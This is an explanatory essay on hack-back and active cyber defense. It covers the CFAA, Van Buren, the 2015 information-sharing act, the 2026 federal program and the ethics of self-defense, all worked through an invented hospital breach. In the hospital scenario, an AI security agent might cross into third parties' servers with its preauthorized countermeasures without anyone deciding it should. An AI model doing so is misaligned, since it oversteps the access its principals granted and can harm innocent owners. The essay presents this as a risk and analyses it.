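# Hack-back and active cyber defense: may a victim, or an AI agent acting for one, enter an attacker's systems?

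## What is hack-back, and what else counts as active cyber defense?

Hack-back means entering, altering or disrupting someone else's computer without their permission, in response to an attack on one's own. It is at the aggressive end of active cyber defense, a range of measures that go beyond passive protection such as firewalls and antivirus software. Active cyber defense also includes decoy servers on a company's own network and code hidden in a file that sends back a signal if the file is stolen. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, prohibits most actions that private victims might take on other people's machines. Companies, lawyers and legislators have argued for more than a decade about whether it should.

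Writers disagree about what "hack back" and "active defense" mean. The law firm Cooley, in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), treats the two terms as synonyms. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), by a task force of the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security at George Washington University, says they are different. *Cyber Offense* (2026), by the lawyers Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, describes how "hack back" has spread from its core meaning, a victim's retaliation inside the attacker's systems, to cover deception on the victim's own network and undercover work on criminal forums.

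In the 1970s General William DePuy of the US Army used "active defense" for a mobile style of land defense that wore an attacker down across a contested area. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, later applied the idea of contested ground to cyber defense but limited it to the defender's own network. Contractors still have no settled vocabulary. In April, Defense One (2026) found that many who supported the government's offensive plans were unsure where offense ends and defense begins. A more useful test is who controls the machine that a measure acts on, and whether that party has agreed to it.

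### How an intrusion reaches its victim

The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security breaks an attack into eight steps, adapting a model known as the cyber kill chain. The attacker scouts for weaknesses, builds malicious software and chooses a victim. He delivers the software, then exploits a vulnerability to gain a foothold and install an access tool. Next he sets up a command-and-control server to direct the compromised computers. He gains further privileges and moves to other systems in the network. Finally, he carries out his goal, which is often exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's network.

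Attackers seldom work from their own machines. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, lists what they usually hide behind: commercial cloud servers, virtual private networks that mask a user's address, and botnets (groups of hijacked machines under one operator's control) of home and small-office routers. Raghavan and colleagues add corporate servers, academic networks and personal devices. Even tracing a rented machine may not identify the attacker, because criminals pay for cloud servers with stolen credit cards, as the consultant Pareekh Jain points out in eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*.

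The victim's logs record the address of the last machine in the chain and nothing about the machine behind it. To trace the attack back another step, an investigator needs records from the last machine or from the company that hosts it. The owner can hand them over, a court or police force can compel their release, or the investigator can break in. The machine called "the attacker's computer" therefore often belongs to someone else. The Justice Department's manual on computer crime, quoted at length in *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* (Rosenzweig, Bucci and Inserra 2017), warns companies against hacking back partly because most attacks come from the compromised systems of unwitting third parties.

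Attribution means establishing which machine, person or group carried out an attack. A victim can thus identify the machine without identifying the person who used it. Google got unusually far after it discovered a breach in late 2009. Its security team followed the intruders to a command-and-control server in Taiwan, concluded that the attacks were probably directed from China, and found at least 30 other targeted companies. According to the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, it remains unclear how Google traced and entered that server. Few victims have Google's staff, and professionals make mistakes too. eSecurity Planet quotes Nick Carr of Microsoft as saying of criminal cases that people are "regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents."

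### An invented case: the hospital

Suppose a hospital's monitoring shows patient records flowing to an unfamiliar server. The server belongs to a small firm abroad that doesn't know it has been hacked. The attacker sends commands through the server and collects the records from it.

An outside provider runs the hospital's security using an AI security agent, an AI system that detects and responds to attacks and chooses some of its actions without step-by-step instruction. The agent has an address, a time and a volume of data, but no evidence of who owns the server, whether the owner is a victim or a criminal, or who is behind the attack.

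The hospital can let the provider act on the hospital's machines, and the provider can pass that permission on to its agent. Neither can authorize entry to the firm's server, because it is an outsider's system, a computer that neither the client nor any consenting party controls. The attacker's own laptop is also an outsider's system, wherever it is.

An automated defender can cross this boundary without anyone deciding that it should. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an agent that continuously scans a network, treats a compromised machine as one more system to query, and uses its preauthorized countermeasures on third-party computers the attacker is using.

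### The scale of measures

*Into the Gray Zone* ranks eleven measures by impact and risk, from information sharing at the low end to "rescue missions" for stolen data at the high end. Rosenzweig and colleagues group the same range of measures into annoyance, attribution and attack. A scale with five steps is enough to sort the hospital's options.

| Measure | What the provider might do | Computer it touches |
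|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and decoys | Record traffic; plant fake patient records on a decoy server | The hospital's |
| Beacons that leave with files | Hide code in records that sends back a location after the theft | The firm's, and perhaps the attacker's |
| Observing the server | Enter it and read its logs and files | The firm's |
| Deleting stolen data | Erase the copied records | The firm's |
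| Disabling the server | Flood, lock or crash it | The firm's, and possibly others that share its hardware |

**Monitoring and decoys** can be quite aggressive in purpose without leaving the defender's own systems. A honeypot is a decoy server that draws intruders in so that defenders can study them; a tarpit slows them down. "Hunting" means finding and evicting intruders who have already passed the outer defenses. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of thieves who try to trick a chief financial officer into making a bank transfer. The company's technicians build a plausible website, invite the thieves to log in and enter their account details, and record the traffic they send, including their internet address, without entering the thieves' systems.

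**Beacons** are pieces of code or links placed in a file. They are the first of these measures that can touch an outsider's system, though only the stronger kind does. The milder kind alerts the owner when someone without permission tries to remove the file from its home network. The stronger kind travels with the file and sends back internet addresses and network details from the foreign machine. In the hospital's case, that machine may be the firm's. But if the attacker only passes the records through the firm's server and opens them elsewhere, the signal may come from his own computer, which is why investigators value the technique.

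Whether this counts as entering someone's computer is debatable. Aspen Digital thinks such beacons are probably unlawful for a private party acting alone, but says the victim might argue in defense that the thief carried the code onto his own system and that the victim sent it no commands afterward.

**Observing the server** leaves less room for doubt, because the defender enters it. The defender may also have to change something on the firm's server to read its logs. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the presidential memorandum behind the new federal program, defines a "Cyber Surveillance Operation" as covert collection of information that involves access without the owner's authorization, including manipulation and temporary disruption where these are essential to the collection.

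**Deleting stolen data** would appeal to a hospital, but the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security advises against trying it. A capable thief hides copies elsewhere in his network or stores them offline, so erasing a file from one server gives little assurance that the data is gone. The center is inconsistent about what to call the act. In one passage it classes hacking back to retrieve or delete stolen data as offensive. In another it counts rescue missions as active defense, and distinguishes them from hack-back because the defender intends to recover data rather than cause damage. Intent is a weak test from the point of view of the firm that owns the server, since a stranger has broken in either way.

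Two variants work even when no intruder is at the keyboard. A booby trap wipes the computer used to steal a file. "White-hat ransomware" would encrypt files on a third party's machine that holds stolen data in transit, and display a notice telling the machine's administrators to contact law enforcement.

**Disabling the server** covers flooding it with traffic, locking it with malicious software or destroying what is on it. The memorandum calls this a "Cyber Effects Operation," which includes manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation and destruction. The harm can spread beyond the firm. Raghavan and colleagues note that an operation against one virtual machine in a cloud may affect the underlying physical equipment, which other customers share.

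Whether an act outside one's own network is hack-back also depends on whether it involves breaking in and whether the system's owner has agreed to it. A bank's security team can search open criminal marketplaces for its customers' card numbers without breaking into anything. If the small firm agrees, the provider can inspect its server, remove the hospital's records and shut the machine down without hacking back.

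### From the first proposals to the 2026 memorandum

Private counterattacks predate the push to legalize them, which began in about 2013. In 1999 Conxion, which hosted the World Trade Organization's servers, traced a flood of hostile traffic to its source and sent it back. In 2004 a company called Symbiot began selling a platform with graduated countermeasures. *Rethinking Active Defense*, a law article, cites news coverage from May 2013 about a report in favor of letting US companies hack back. The 2016 Republican platform included a provision on active cyber defense. Members of Congress introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have legalized some measures beyond a victim's own network, in 2017 and 2019, but Congress passed neither version. *Private active cyber defense and (international) cyber security* (Broeders, 2021) describes the subject as a recurring one in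 American debate.

It recurred in March 2026, when the Trump administration's cyber strategy promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. CyberScoop reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told an audience soon afterward that he did not mean companies running offensive campaigns. On August 12 the president signed the memorandum, which orders a program in which vetted US companies, under federal control, conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal groups. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported on October 15 that payment and protections for the companies remained unresolved.

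### The main camps

Supporters of the ban argue that hacking back could harm the innocent owners of hijacked machines, escalate the conflict or spoil a police investigation, and that it is likely to break another country's law. They think the hospital should cut the connection, preserve its logs and call the authorities. The Justice Department's manual likewise tells companies not to take offensive measures, even ones they could describe as defensive.

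A second camp would permit limited self-help, arguing that government lacks the resources to defend every company. Its members ask for less than the word "hack-back" suggests. The Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017) calls for guiding principles on a spectrum of active measures that excludes hacking back. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security wants Congress to ensure that statutes do not prohibit low- and medium-risk measures, and would reserve the most aggressive ones for close cooperation with government. Rosenzweig and colleagues, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, would let anyone use techniques that annoy an attacker, but would limit techniques that identify one to certified firms, modeled on licensed security guards. Only law enforcement or its close collaborators could carry out attacks. This camp and the defenders of the ban therefore disagree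 mainly about beacons and observation. Bolder proposals include "cyber letters of marque," modeled on the commissions that once let private ships seize foreign property. Rosenzweig and colleagues reject those because a profit motive would encourage looting.

The third camp would permit action only under state direction. Aspen Digital advises companies that want to go beyond their own systems to work with law enforcement or seek a court's authorization. The August memorandum is the most ambitious version of the idea. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, Cooper and Chertoff (2026) judge it closer to defense contracting than to earlier proposals for independent hack-back. The memorandum allows actions on the upper steps of the scale, including disruption and destruction, which most advocates of self-help would deny to a company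 acting alone, but it takes the decision away from the victim. The hospital could give its evidence to a Participating Company, which is a company the government has admitted to the program. That company could propose an operation, and federal officials would decide whether it went ahead.

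## What does the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbid a victim to do?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to enter someone else's system without authorization and obtain information from it. It also makes it a crime to damage such a system, in some cases even without entering it. The law has no exception for victims of an attack. Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, two years after the first federal computer-crime statute. The parts most relevant to hack-back are paragraphs (a)(2)(C), on entry, and (a)(5), on damage, of section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code.

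### Entry and damage

A person violates (a)(2)(C) if he "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. A prosecutor has to prove that he meant to enter, that he lacked permission, and that he obtained information, but not that he caused any harm. Reading the log files on the small firm's server would be enough.

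The Act's definition of "protected computer" covers nearly every computer. It includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, and computers abroad if their use affects US commerce or communication. Barrett (2021) wrote for the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States* that the prohibition now applies, at a minimum, to all information on all computers that connect to the internet. The definition has no exclusion for a computer that a criminal owns or is using to commit a crime, so the attacker's laptop has the same protection as the firm's server.

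"Damage" is just as broad. It means corrupting data, programs, systems or information, or making them less available, to any degree. Deleting or encrypting a file is damage, and so is crashing a server, even if it restarts an hour later. The offenses in (a)(5) differ mainly in what the person did and how deliberately he caused the damage.

| Offense | What it covers | Longest prison term for a first offense |
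|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentional entry without authorization that obtains information | 1 year, or 5 years if an aggravating factor applies |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending code or commands and intentionally causing damage | 1 year, or 10 years with a listed harm; more for serious injury or death |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional entry without authorization that recklessly causes damage | 1 year, or 5 years with a listed harm |
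| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional entry without authorization that causes damage and loss | 1 year |

An (a)(2) offense is aggravated if it is committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if it is committed to further another crime or a tort, or if the information is worth more than $5,000. A security company that breaks into servers for paying clients might have trouble denying that it acted for commercial advantage, and a large set of patient records could well be worth more than $5,000.

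The harms listed for (a)(5) include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to ten or more protected computers within a year, and the actual or potential impairment of someone's medical care. A defender who crashes a server he knows only by its address can't rule these harms out. He can also violate (a)(5)(A) without entering the machine, for example by flooding it with traffic from outside.

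The Act also prohibits attempts and conspiracies. A provider that tries to break into the firm's server and fails may still have committed a crime, and so may a hospital manager who agreed to the plan. On conviction, the court must also order the defendant to forfeit his interest in the equipment he used.

### The owner's right to sue

Under subsection (g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue the violator for compensation and an injunction. The plaintiff must show one of the listed harms, other than damage to ten or more computers, and must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. If the only listed harm is a loss of at least $5,000, the plaintiff can recover only economic damages.

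The $5,000 threshold is easy to reach because "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system, along with revenue lost while service is down. The small firm would have to hire someone to find out who had been in its server and what they had changed, which could alone cost more than $5,000, even if the hospital's provider had only read data. Raghavan and colleagues add that collateral damage could lead to tort claims and draw regulators' attention.

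### Why a good motive doesn't help

None of the offenses in the table depends on why the person acted. "Intentionally" in (a)(2) describes the entry, so it covers a defender who deliberately breaks in to find a thief. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress required an intent to defraud in (a)(4) and an intent to extort in (a)(7), so the lack of a similar requirement in (a)(2)(C) and (a)(5) is unlikely to be an oversight.

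The Supreme Court considered a case involving an improper motive in *Van Buren*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a law enforcement database for a license plate in return for about $5,000. The man who asked him to do it was working with the FBI. Van Buren logged in with valid credentials, and both sides agreed that he was entitled to obtain license-plate records, although his department's policy restricted searches to police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

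In 2021 the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that a person exceeds authorized access only when he obtains information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to him. An improper reason for looking at records he can already open isn't enough. She described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter a given area within it. The 1984 statute had mentioned the purposes for which an insider used his access. Congress later removed those words, and Barrett took the removal as evidence that the statute should not be read to depend on purpose.

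*Van Buren* narrowed the law for insiders who misuse access they already have. It did not help people with no permission at all, whom the opinion calls outside hackers, and a victim who breaks into a server is in that position. If a corrupt purpose doesn't make permitted access a violation, it is hard to see how a good purpose could excuse access without permission. Aspen Digital more cautiously infers that the constructive goals of a hack-back "might be irrelevant" after *Van Buren*. This inference extends the Court's reasoning and is not part of its holding, because the case didn't involve a well-meaning outsider.

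The Supreme Court also left open, in a footnote in *Van Buren*, whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, reads the decision as settling that the CFAA is a trespass statute and leaving lower courts to decide which barriers are real and which are mere "speed bumps." He favors a test based on authentication, such as a password check.

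That leaves some uncertainty about careless attackers. Suppose the thief puts the hospital's records on a web page that anyone can open without a password. A provider that opens the page has arguably bypassed no access controls. Raghavan and colleagues treat open criminal forums as generally permissible to visit for the same reason. Guessing a password or exploiting a flaw in the server's software, by contrast, would bypass access controls.

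### The argument from stolen data

Some lawyers have argued that the statute allows victims to do more than this. Stewart Baker (a former official of the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security), Orin Kerr (a law professor and former computer crime prosecutor) and Eugene Volokh (also a law professor) debated the point in a series of blog posts, collected as *the hackback debate*. Schneier (2012), in *Hackback*, linked to the collection in November 2012.

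Baker started from a discovery by student interns at a security firm, who found that the remote access tools attackers use to control compromised machines were full of vulnerabilities. A victim could tamper with the tool on his own network, then use it to get into the command-and-control server and perhaps the attacker's own computer. Baker considered the tampering plainly lawful, because a victim may modify any code on his own machines, including code a hacker put there.

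Baker based the rest of his argument on the word "authorization," which the CFAA doesn't define. The thief can say that he owns the computer and nobody else may look inside. The victim can answer, in Baker's words, "It may be your computer but it's my data," and claim a right to follow stolen property wherever the thief takes it. Baker argued that if both readings are plausible, a criminal court should apply the rule of lenity and choose the one that favors the defendant. He applied this even to an innocent third party's server, when the owner had already lost control of it and the victim couldn't have known the owner was innocent. But he said a victim who damaged the server would lose the argument.

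Kerr replied that the owner or operator of a computer decides who may enter it, as a landowner does, and that the statute prohibits unauthorized access to "a computer," not to data. If a neighbor borrows a baseball glove and keeps it, the glove's owner doesn't gain a right to break into everything the neighbor owns. Kerr also objected that Baker's theory would let copyright holders search the machine of anyone they suspected of having pirated files. It would even let a hacking victim forbid the hacker to use the hacker's own computer, making it a federal crime for him to turn it on.

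Baker denied that this followed. He wrote that two people can both be entitled to be in the same place, such as a demonstrator and a police officer on the National Mall, without either having the right to expel the other. In his view, courts could recognize a right to gather evidence without recognizing a right to do harm, and could require something like probable cause rather than good faith. He cited the statute's definition of "exceeds authorized access," which covers a person who obtains information he "is not entitled so to obtain." He read that wording as equating authorization with entitlement, and he considered a victim entitled to his own data.

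*Van Buren* depended on that same phrase nine years later, and the decision weakens Baker's argument. Barrett read "entitled so to obtain" as covering only the right to get information by using a computer that one is authorized to access. Her example was an employee who may request paper personnel files from human resources but has no access to the electronic ones. His right to the paper copy doesn't excuse hacking into the digital version. A hospital's right to its patient records likewise gives it no right to get them through the firm's server. Besides, the definition applies only to someone who has accessed a computer "with authorization," which the hospital's provider has not done.

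Kerr also objected that nobody knows what it means to own data. He asked whether a blogger may hack a reader's computer to get back a copy of a post that the reader saved without permission. The physical analogy was weaker than Baker supposed, because a person who breaks into a house to retrieve his own belongings still commits trespass. Defendants in such cases usually concede the trespass and use their ownership only to contest the more serious charge of burglary.

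The statute's text favors Kerr's reading, and the Supreme Court has since adopted much of his approach. Baker's stronger point was about policy, where the two disagreed less. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hackback Debates*, Baker reported that Kerr had conceded on a later podcast that a tailored amendment to the CFAA was worth considering. Baker accepted that private parties should mainly collect evidence and that government needs some check on abuses. They also agreed that a company can work under the authority of a law enforcement agency, whose lawful activities subsection (f) exempts.

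### Defense of property and necessity

A defendant can also admit that he lacked authorization and argue that the circumstances justified what he did. Volokh pointed out that the CFAA's failure to mention self-defense is weak evidence that the defense is unavailable, because federal courts accept self-defense in assault cases even though the federal assault statute doesn't mention it either. Judges developed such defenses, including defense of property, over centuries, and in his view Congress legislates on the assumption that they apply unless it says otherwise.

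Kerr doubted that the common-law defense extends to hacking. He relied on *Dixon v. United States* (2006), a duress case in which the Supreme Court asked what Congress would have wanted for the particular offense. Kerr knew of no evidence that anyone in Congress had heard of hacking back when it passed the CFAA. Congress did consider exceptions, and wrote one for law enforcement and intelligence agencies but none for victims. Volokh answered that *Dixon* was mainly about who must prove duress, and that the Court there had followed the common-law rule. He added that legislators seldom think about defenses when they write a statute, which is why the common law supplies them.

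Kerr and Volokh also disagreed about how far to rely on the older cases. Kerr found only about 30 federal criminal cases that applied or discussed defense of property, nearly all about physical assault. The Model Penal Code, a template that has influenced federal courts, limits the defense to land and "tangible, movable property." Volokh replied that prosecutors rarely charge someone who punches a thief to save a briefcase, so the scarcity of cases shows little. Another section of the code allows interference with property where tort law would excuse it, and courts extend common-law defenses by analogy.

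Even if Volokh is right that the defense exists, it would fit the hospital's case badly. Under a standard treatise he quoted, when someone unjustifiably threatens another person's property, the defender may harm *the aggressor* when and to the extent necessary to protect it, in a way that is reasonable for the threat. The small firm isn't the aggressor, and breaking into its server isn't necessary because the hospital can stop the theft by blocking the connection at its own end. Volokh also stressed that the law allows force only to stop an attack, never to punish one. By the time the provider found the records on the firm's server, that part of the theft would be over. The defense would fit better if a flood of traffic were still under way and the victim couldn't filter it.

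Volokh himself was far from certain, and noted that a court might rule out the defense for computer break-ins altogether. He also noted that a defender may hit a machine that isn't attacking him, and that disabling a hijacked computer could kill someone if the computer belonged to an airport or a 911 center. The law generally allows only nonlethal force in defense of property.

Kerr thought Baker should have argued necessity, the defense that the circumstances justified unlawful conduct. Rescuers who trespass have to rely on it. But Kerr called the defense controversial in federal law, Baker said that at worst it doesn't exist, and Volokh wasn't sure either. It is also an affirmative defense, so a defendant could raise it only after a prosecutor had brought charges. Baker complained that this gives companies little comfort. Kerr agreed, but said that had no bearing on what the law is. Baker's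 complaint is still more useful to a hospital that has to decide tonight what to do.

### Court rulings, prosecutions and official advice

No known ruling settles these arguments. Baker wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had litigated whether a victim may hack an attacker's machine, and Kerr also said there were no cases yet. Those remarks are at least fourteen years old, but in a 2025 essay published by Aspen Digital, the former Justice Department lawyer John Carlin still called the legality and scope of hack-back tactics an open question. Neither he nor Raghavan and colleagues, writing in May 2026, cited a decision about a victim who hacked back.

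Neither survey mentions a prosecution of a victim. There may still have been one, since a case that ended in a quiet plea might attract little notice. But the absence suggests that the risk of prison, which every lawyer in this field mentions, has so far been based on the text of the statute and not on past convictions. Some people do hack back and hear nothing more about it. When Schneier (2025) posted Carlin's conclusions in *On Hacking Back*, one reader replied that he had routinely traced and hacked back attackers for more than 20 years, and had once broken into the router of a botnet's control machine and crashed it. Nobody has verified the story, and he said he had assumed that it was legal.

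The Justice Department's advice doesn't encourage victims to rely on this. In a passage Baker quoted, its computer-crime manual warns that hacking back "may be illegal, regardless of the motive." Baker took "may" as a clue that the department's own lawyers found the law ambiguous, but the clue is slight, since lawyers hedge advice about facts they haven't seen. The manual is only guidance, so it can't make an act criminal. But the department decides whether to bring federal charges, and its manual doesn't promise victims leniency.

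### What the 2015 act permits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to a federal license for active defense, but it doesn't authorize a victim to enter an attacker's systems without permission. Its main purpose is to encourage companies to share threat information with each other and the government by protecting them from liability when they do. Section 104 also authorizes a private entity, for cybersecurity purposes, to monitor its own information systems and operate a "defensive measure" on them. It may do the same on another entity's systems with that entity's written authorization.

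Written authorization allows the hospital's outside provider to defend the hospital's network, but it doesn't cover the firm's server unless the firm also agrees. The act's definition of "defensive measure" also excludes anything that would make another entity's system or information unusable or substantially harm it. Raghavan and colleagues read the act as prohibiting any operation on an attacker's infrastructure. Aspen Digital sees some room for limited private tactics if the government approves them. Under both readings, a company may not carry out such operations on its own.

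The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was still in force in early December 2026, but only through December 11. Congress gave it ten years, to September 30, 2025, and has since extended it for short periods. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed briefly twice, during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 and again in early 2026. According to the law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026), the extension that followed in February changed only the end date and left the definitions as they were.

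Banks, utilities and other industries wanted the 2015 act's protections to last through 2035, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The House had passed a defense bill that would extend them that long, but the Senate had not taken up its own version (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). On December 3, Senate leaders were still negotiating a package to fund the government and possibly carry the defense bill, according to Richman (2026) in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, which doesn't mention the 2015 act. If the act expired, companies would lose its liability protections and its express permission to monitor and defend, but the CFAA's ban on entering other people's computers would not change.

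### Which techniques are lawful?

The table sorts the main techniques by how the law would treat a private US company that used them without an outsider's consent or the backing of a court or agency. The labels reflect the text of the CFAA and the two recent legal surveys. No court has ruled on victims, so even "unlawful" means there is a very strong argument against the technique, not a settled precedent.

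| Technique | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy on one's own network | Lawful | The intruder comes to the defender's machine |
| Packet capture on one's own network | Lawful | It records traffic that enters or leaves the defender's systems |
| Beacon that reports after theft | Disputed | It runs on an outsider's system, but the thief took it there |
| Scanning an outsider's system | Disputed | It probes the machine, perhaps without entering it |
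| Deletion of stolen files | Unlawful | It requires entry and impairs the availability of data |
| Flooding | Unlawful | It impairs the availability of a system, even without entry |
| Server takeover | Unlawful | It requires entry and usually alters or disables the system |

**Decoys and packet capture** (storing network traffic for investigators to study later) are lawful only within the defender's own network. Raghavan and colleagues warn that a defender who uses a decoy site to install a tracking cookie, a keystroke recorder or screenshot software on a visitor's device could violate the CFAA, the federal Wiretap Act and state wiretap laws. Aspen Digital also considers "dye packets" permissible. These automatically encrypt a file when an intruder opens or takes it, so the intruder can't read it.

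**Beacons** are the hardest to classify. A victim can argue that the thief carried the code off himself, so the victim neither "intentionally accesses" the thief's machine nor "knowingly causes the transmission" of code to it. But the victim designed the code to run on someone else's machine and report back, which is some evidence of intent. Much may depend on what the beacon does. A link that makes the thief's software contact the victim's server reveals little more than an ordinary visit to a website would. Code that searches the machine for identifying details looks more like entry. Raghavan and colleagues say that a beacon which keeps reporting after a theft "could violate the CFAA." A victim can make the same argument about transmission for a booby trap that wipes the thief's disk, but the trap is harder to defend because its whole purpose is to cause damage.

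**Scanning** means sending requests to a machine to learn which services it runs and where it is vulnerable. Barrett described access as entering a system or a part of one, so a defender who only records which requests get a response has arguably not accessed the machine. But Aspen Digital notes that courts have interpreted "access" extremely broadly, and Raghavan and colleagues think that scanning attackers' infrastructure, or any network the defender has no authority over, could violate the act. Deeper probing weakens the defender's case, because testing whether a known flaw can be used to enter a server is close to trying to enter it.

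There is little dispute that the CFAA forbids **deletion, flooding and takeover**. Raghavan and colleagues call CFAA exposure "near certain" for a private company that uses technical means to neutralize an attacker's systems. Even Baker, who would let victims enter an innocent party's server to gather evidence, wouldn't defend them if they damaged it.

Other statutes can apply to measures that involve no hacking. An investigator who poses as a real person, such as a fraud victim, to get into a criminal forum risks a charge of aggravated identity theft, which carries a mandatory two years in prison. Buying stolen data or malware for analysis can raise money laundering and sanctions issues.

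### What the hospital can do

The hospital can block the connection to the firm's server, log all the traffic, and set decoys in case the intruder returns. It can encrypt the remaining records so that another theft would yield nothing useful. Its provider can do all of this with the hospital's written authorization.

If the provider had planted beacons in the records before the theft, it could face a dispute over whether it had accessed the firm's server or the thief's laptop. If it logged in to the server to find out where the records went next, it would commit the offense in (a)(2)(C), however good its reasons. This would be true even if the server turned out to belong to the attacker, since the attacker hadn't given permission either. Erasing the records would add a damage offense, and the firm could sue for cleanup costs. Raghavan and colleagues say that leaving the decision to an AI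 agent wouldn't shield the organization from liability.

The provider can also contact the firm, or ask the company that hosts the server to pass on a message. If the firm consents, the CFAA would no longer prohibit entry, although the law of the firm's own country might. The 2015 act requires written authorization, so the provider should get the firm's agreement in writing before accessing the server.

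## Does being attacked give a victim a moral right to enter the attacker's system?

Being attacked gives a victim a moral right to stop the attack, but only rarely a right to enter someone else's computer to do it. The case for entry is strongest while the attack is still going on and the victim can't stop it from within their own systems. It is much weaker if the computer belongs to an innocent third party, and it fails if the victim aims to make the attacker suffer. The CFAA doesn't settle the moral question, because a law can forbid something morally permissible.

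### Defense, recapture, pursuit and punishment

Self-defense usually requires that the victim face a wrongful threat, that the harm be happening or about to happen, and that force be both necessary to prevent it and proportionate. In *Ethics of Hacking Back* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin illustrates these conditions with intruders who break into a house at night. The householder may fight an intruder who threatens him, but he probably may not hunt down one who has fled. He also has no compelling reason to use force on a child who didn't know any better.

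The philosopher Kenneth Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, adds that the force must be likely to harm only the people responsible for the attack. Most theorists make an exception that allows force against an innocent attacker, such as someone too insane to be responsible for his actions. Michael Otsuka, whom Himma cites, rejects this exception because he sees no moral difference between an innocent attacker and an innocent bystander. Himma thinks hijacked computers seem to count as innocent attackers. If so, a victim might be entitled to use some force against the small firm's server while the thief is working through it, even though the firm has done nothing wrong.

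Recapture means taking stolen property back from the thief. John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), treats it as part of a right to reparation, which belongs only to the injured person, though others may help him. Hot pursuit means chasing a wrongdoer straight from the scene. Himma gives the example of a private security officer who follows a robber onto the land of someone who isn't home. Himma thinks the officer may enter, even if the owner were home and refused permission, because catching the robber matters far more than a brief trespass.

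Locke wrote that punishment should make the crime "an ill bargain to the offender" and frighten others away from it, whereas reparation makes good the victim's loss. A magistrate may therefore pardon the crime but may not cancel what the criminal owes the victim. A company that crashes a thief's server after the theft to teach him a lesson is punishing him, even if it calls the operation active defense.

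### The hospital at three moments

| Moment | Defense | Recapture | Pursuit | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While records are leaving | Yes, but usually from the hospital's own side | Possible for records already copied | Strongest, because the trail is live | No |
| An hour later | Only if it would prevent further harm | Doubtful, because the thief may have copies | Weak | No |
| A month later | Only against a new attack | Very doubtful | None; it is now an investigation | No |

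While the records are being stolen, the threat is wrongful and under way, but entry fails the necessity test, as it does in law, because the provider can block the connection instead. Suppose the hospital can't cut the connection because intensive care depends on it, but the provider can end the theft by stopping a single program on the server. Entry would then meet all four conditions, with little harm to the firm. Crashing the whole server would be harder to justify, since the provider doesn't know what else the firm runs on it.

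An hour later, the transfer is over. Himma's principle could still justify some defensive force, because it also covers force needed to prevent an attack from resulting in harm, and much of the harm to patients would come later, if the thief sold or published their records. Deleting the copy on the server would prevent that harm if it were the only copy and the thief were about to collect it, but the provider has no way to know this. Pursuit has also become difficult. Himma compares tracing an attack to tracing a telephone call, which works only while the caller is on the line.

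A month later, the hospital can no longer say that it had no time to call the police, though it may say that the police did nothing. Lin asks whether a delayed response might still count as defense if the threat persists, as it can in war, but leaves the question open. If the same group broke in again, the hospital could defend itself against the new intrusion, but it wouldn't gain a right to retaliate for the earlier one.

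### What does it mean to recover data?

Taking back a stolen car returns it to the owner and deprives the thief of it. The hospital had its records all along but lost control over who else can read them, and Lin asks how anyone can "steal a secret back." Deletion might still help if a careless thief kept only one copy, but the hospital couldn't honestly tell its patients that their records were safe.

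The comparison with a stolen car works better if the attacker has wiped or encrypted the hospital's records and the only usable copy is on the firm's server. Copying the records back would then restore something the hospital had lost, and could leave the firm's data untouched. The hospital should still ask the firm first if there is time.

Companies may also say they want to recover data when they mean they want to find out where it went. Knowing this could help a hospital warn its patients, but finding it out is investigation, which the right to take back one's property doesn't cover.

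### Locke on private enforcement

Locke imagined people living without a government, in what he called the state of nature. He thought they would still be subject to a moral law, discoverable by reason, that forbids harming others in their "life, health, liberty, or possessions." He argued that this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it, and that since no one naturally has authority over anyone else, everyone must have the right to enforce it.

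He expected readers to find this strange, so he offered a second argument. A state punishes foreigners for crimes they commit on its territory, although its legislature has no authority over them. Its magistrates must therefore be using a right that any person would have without a government.

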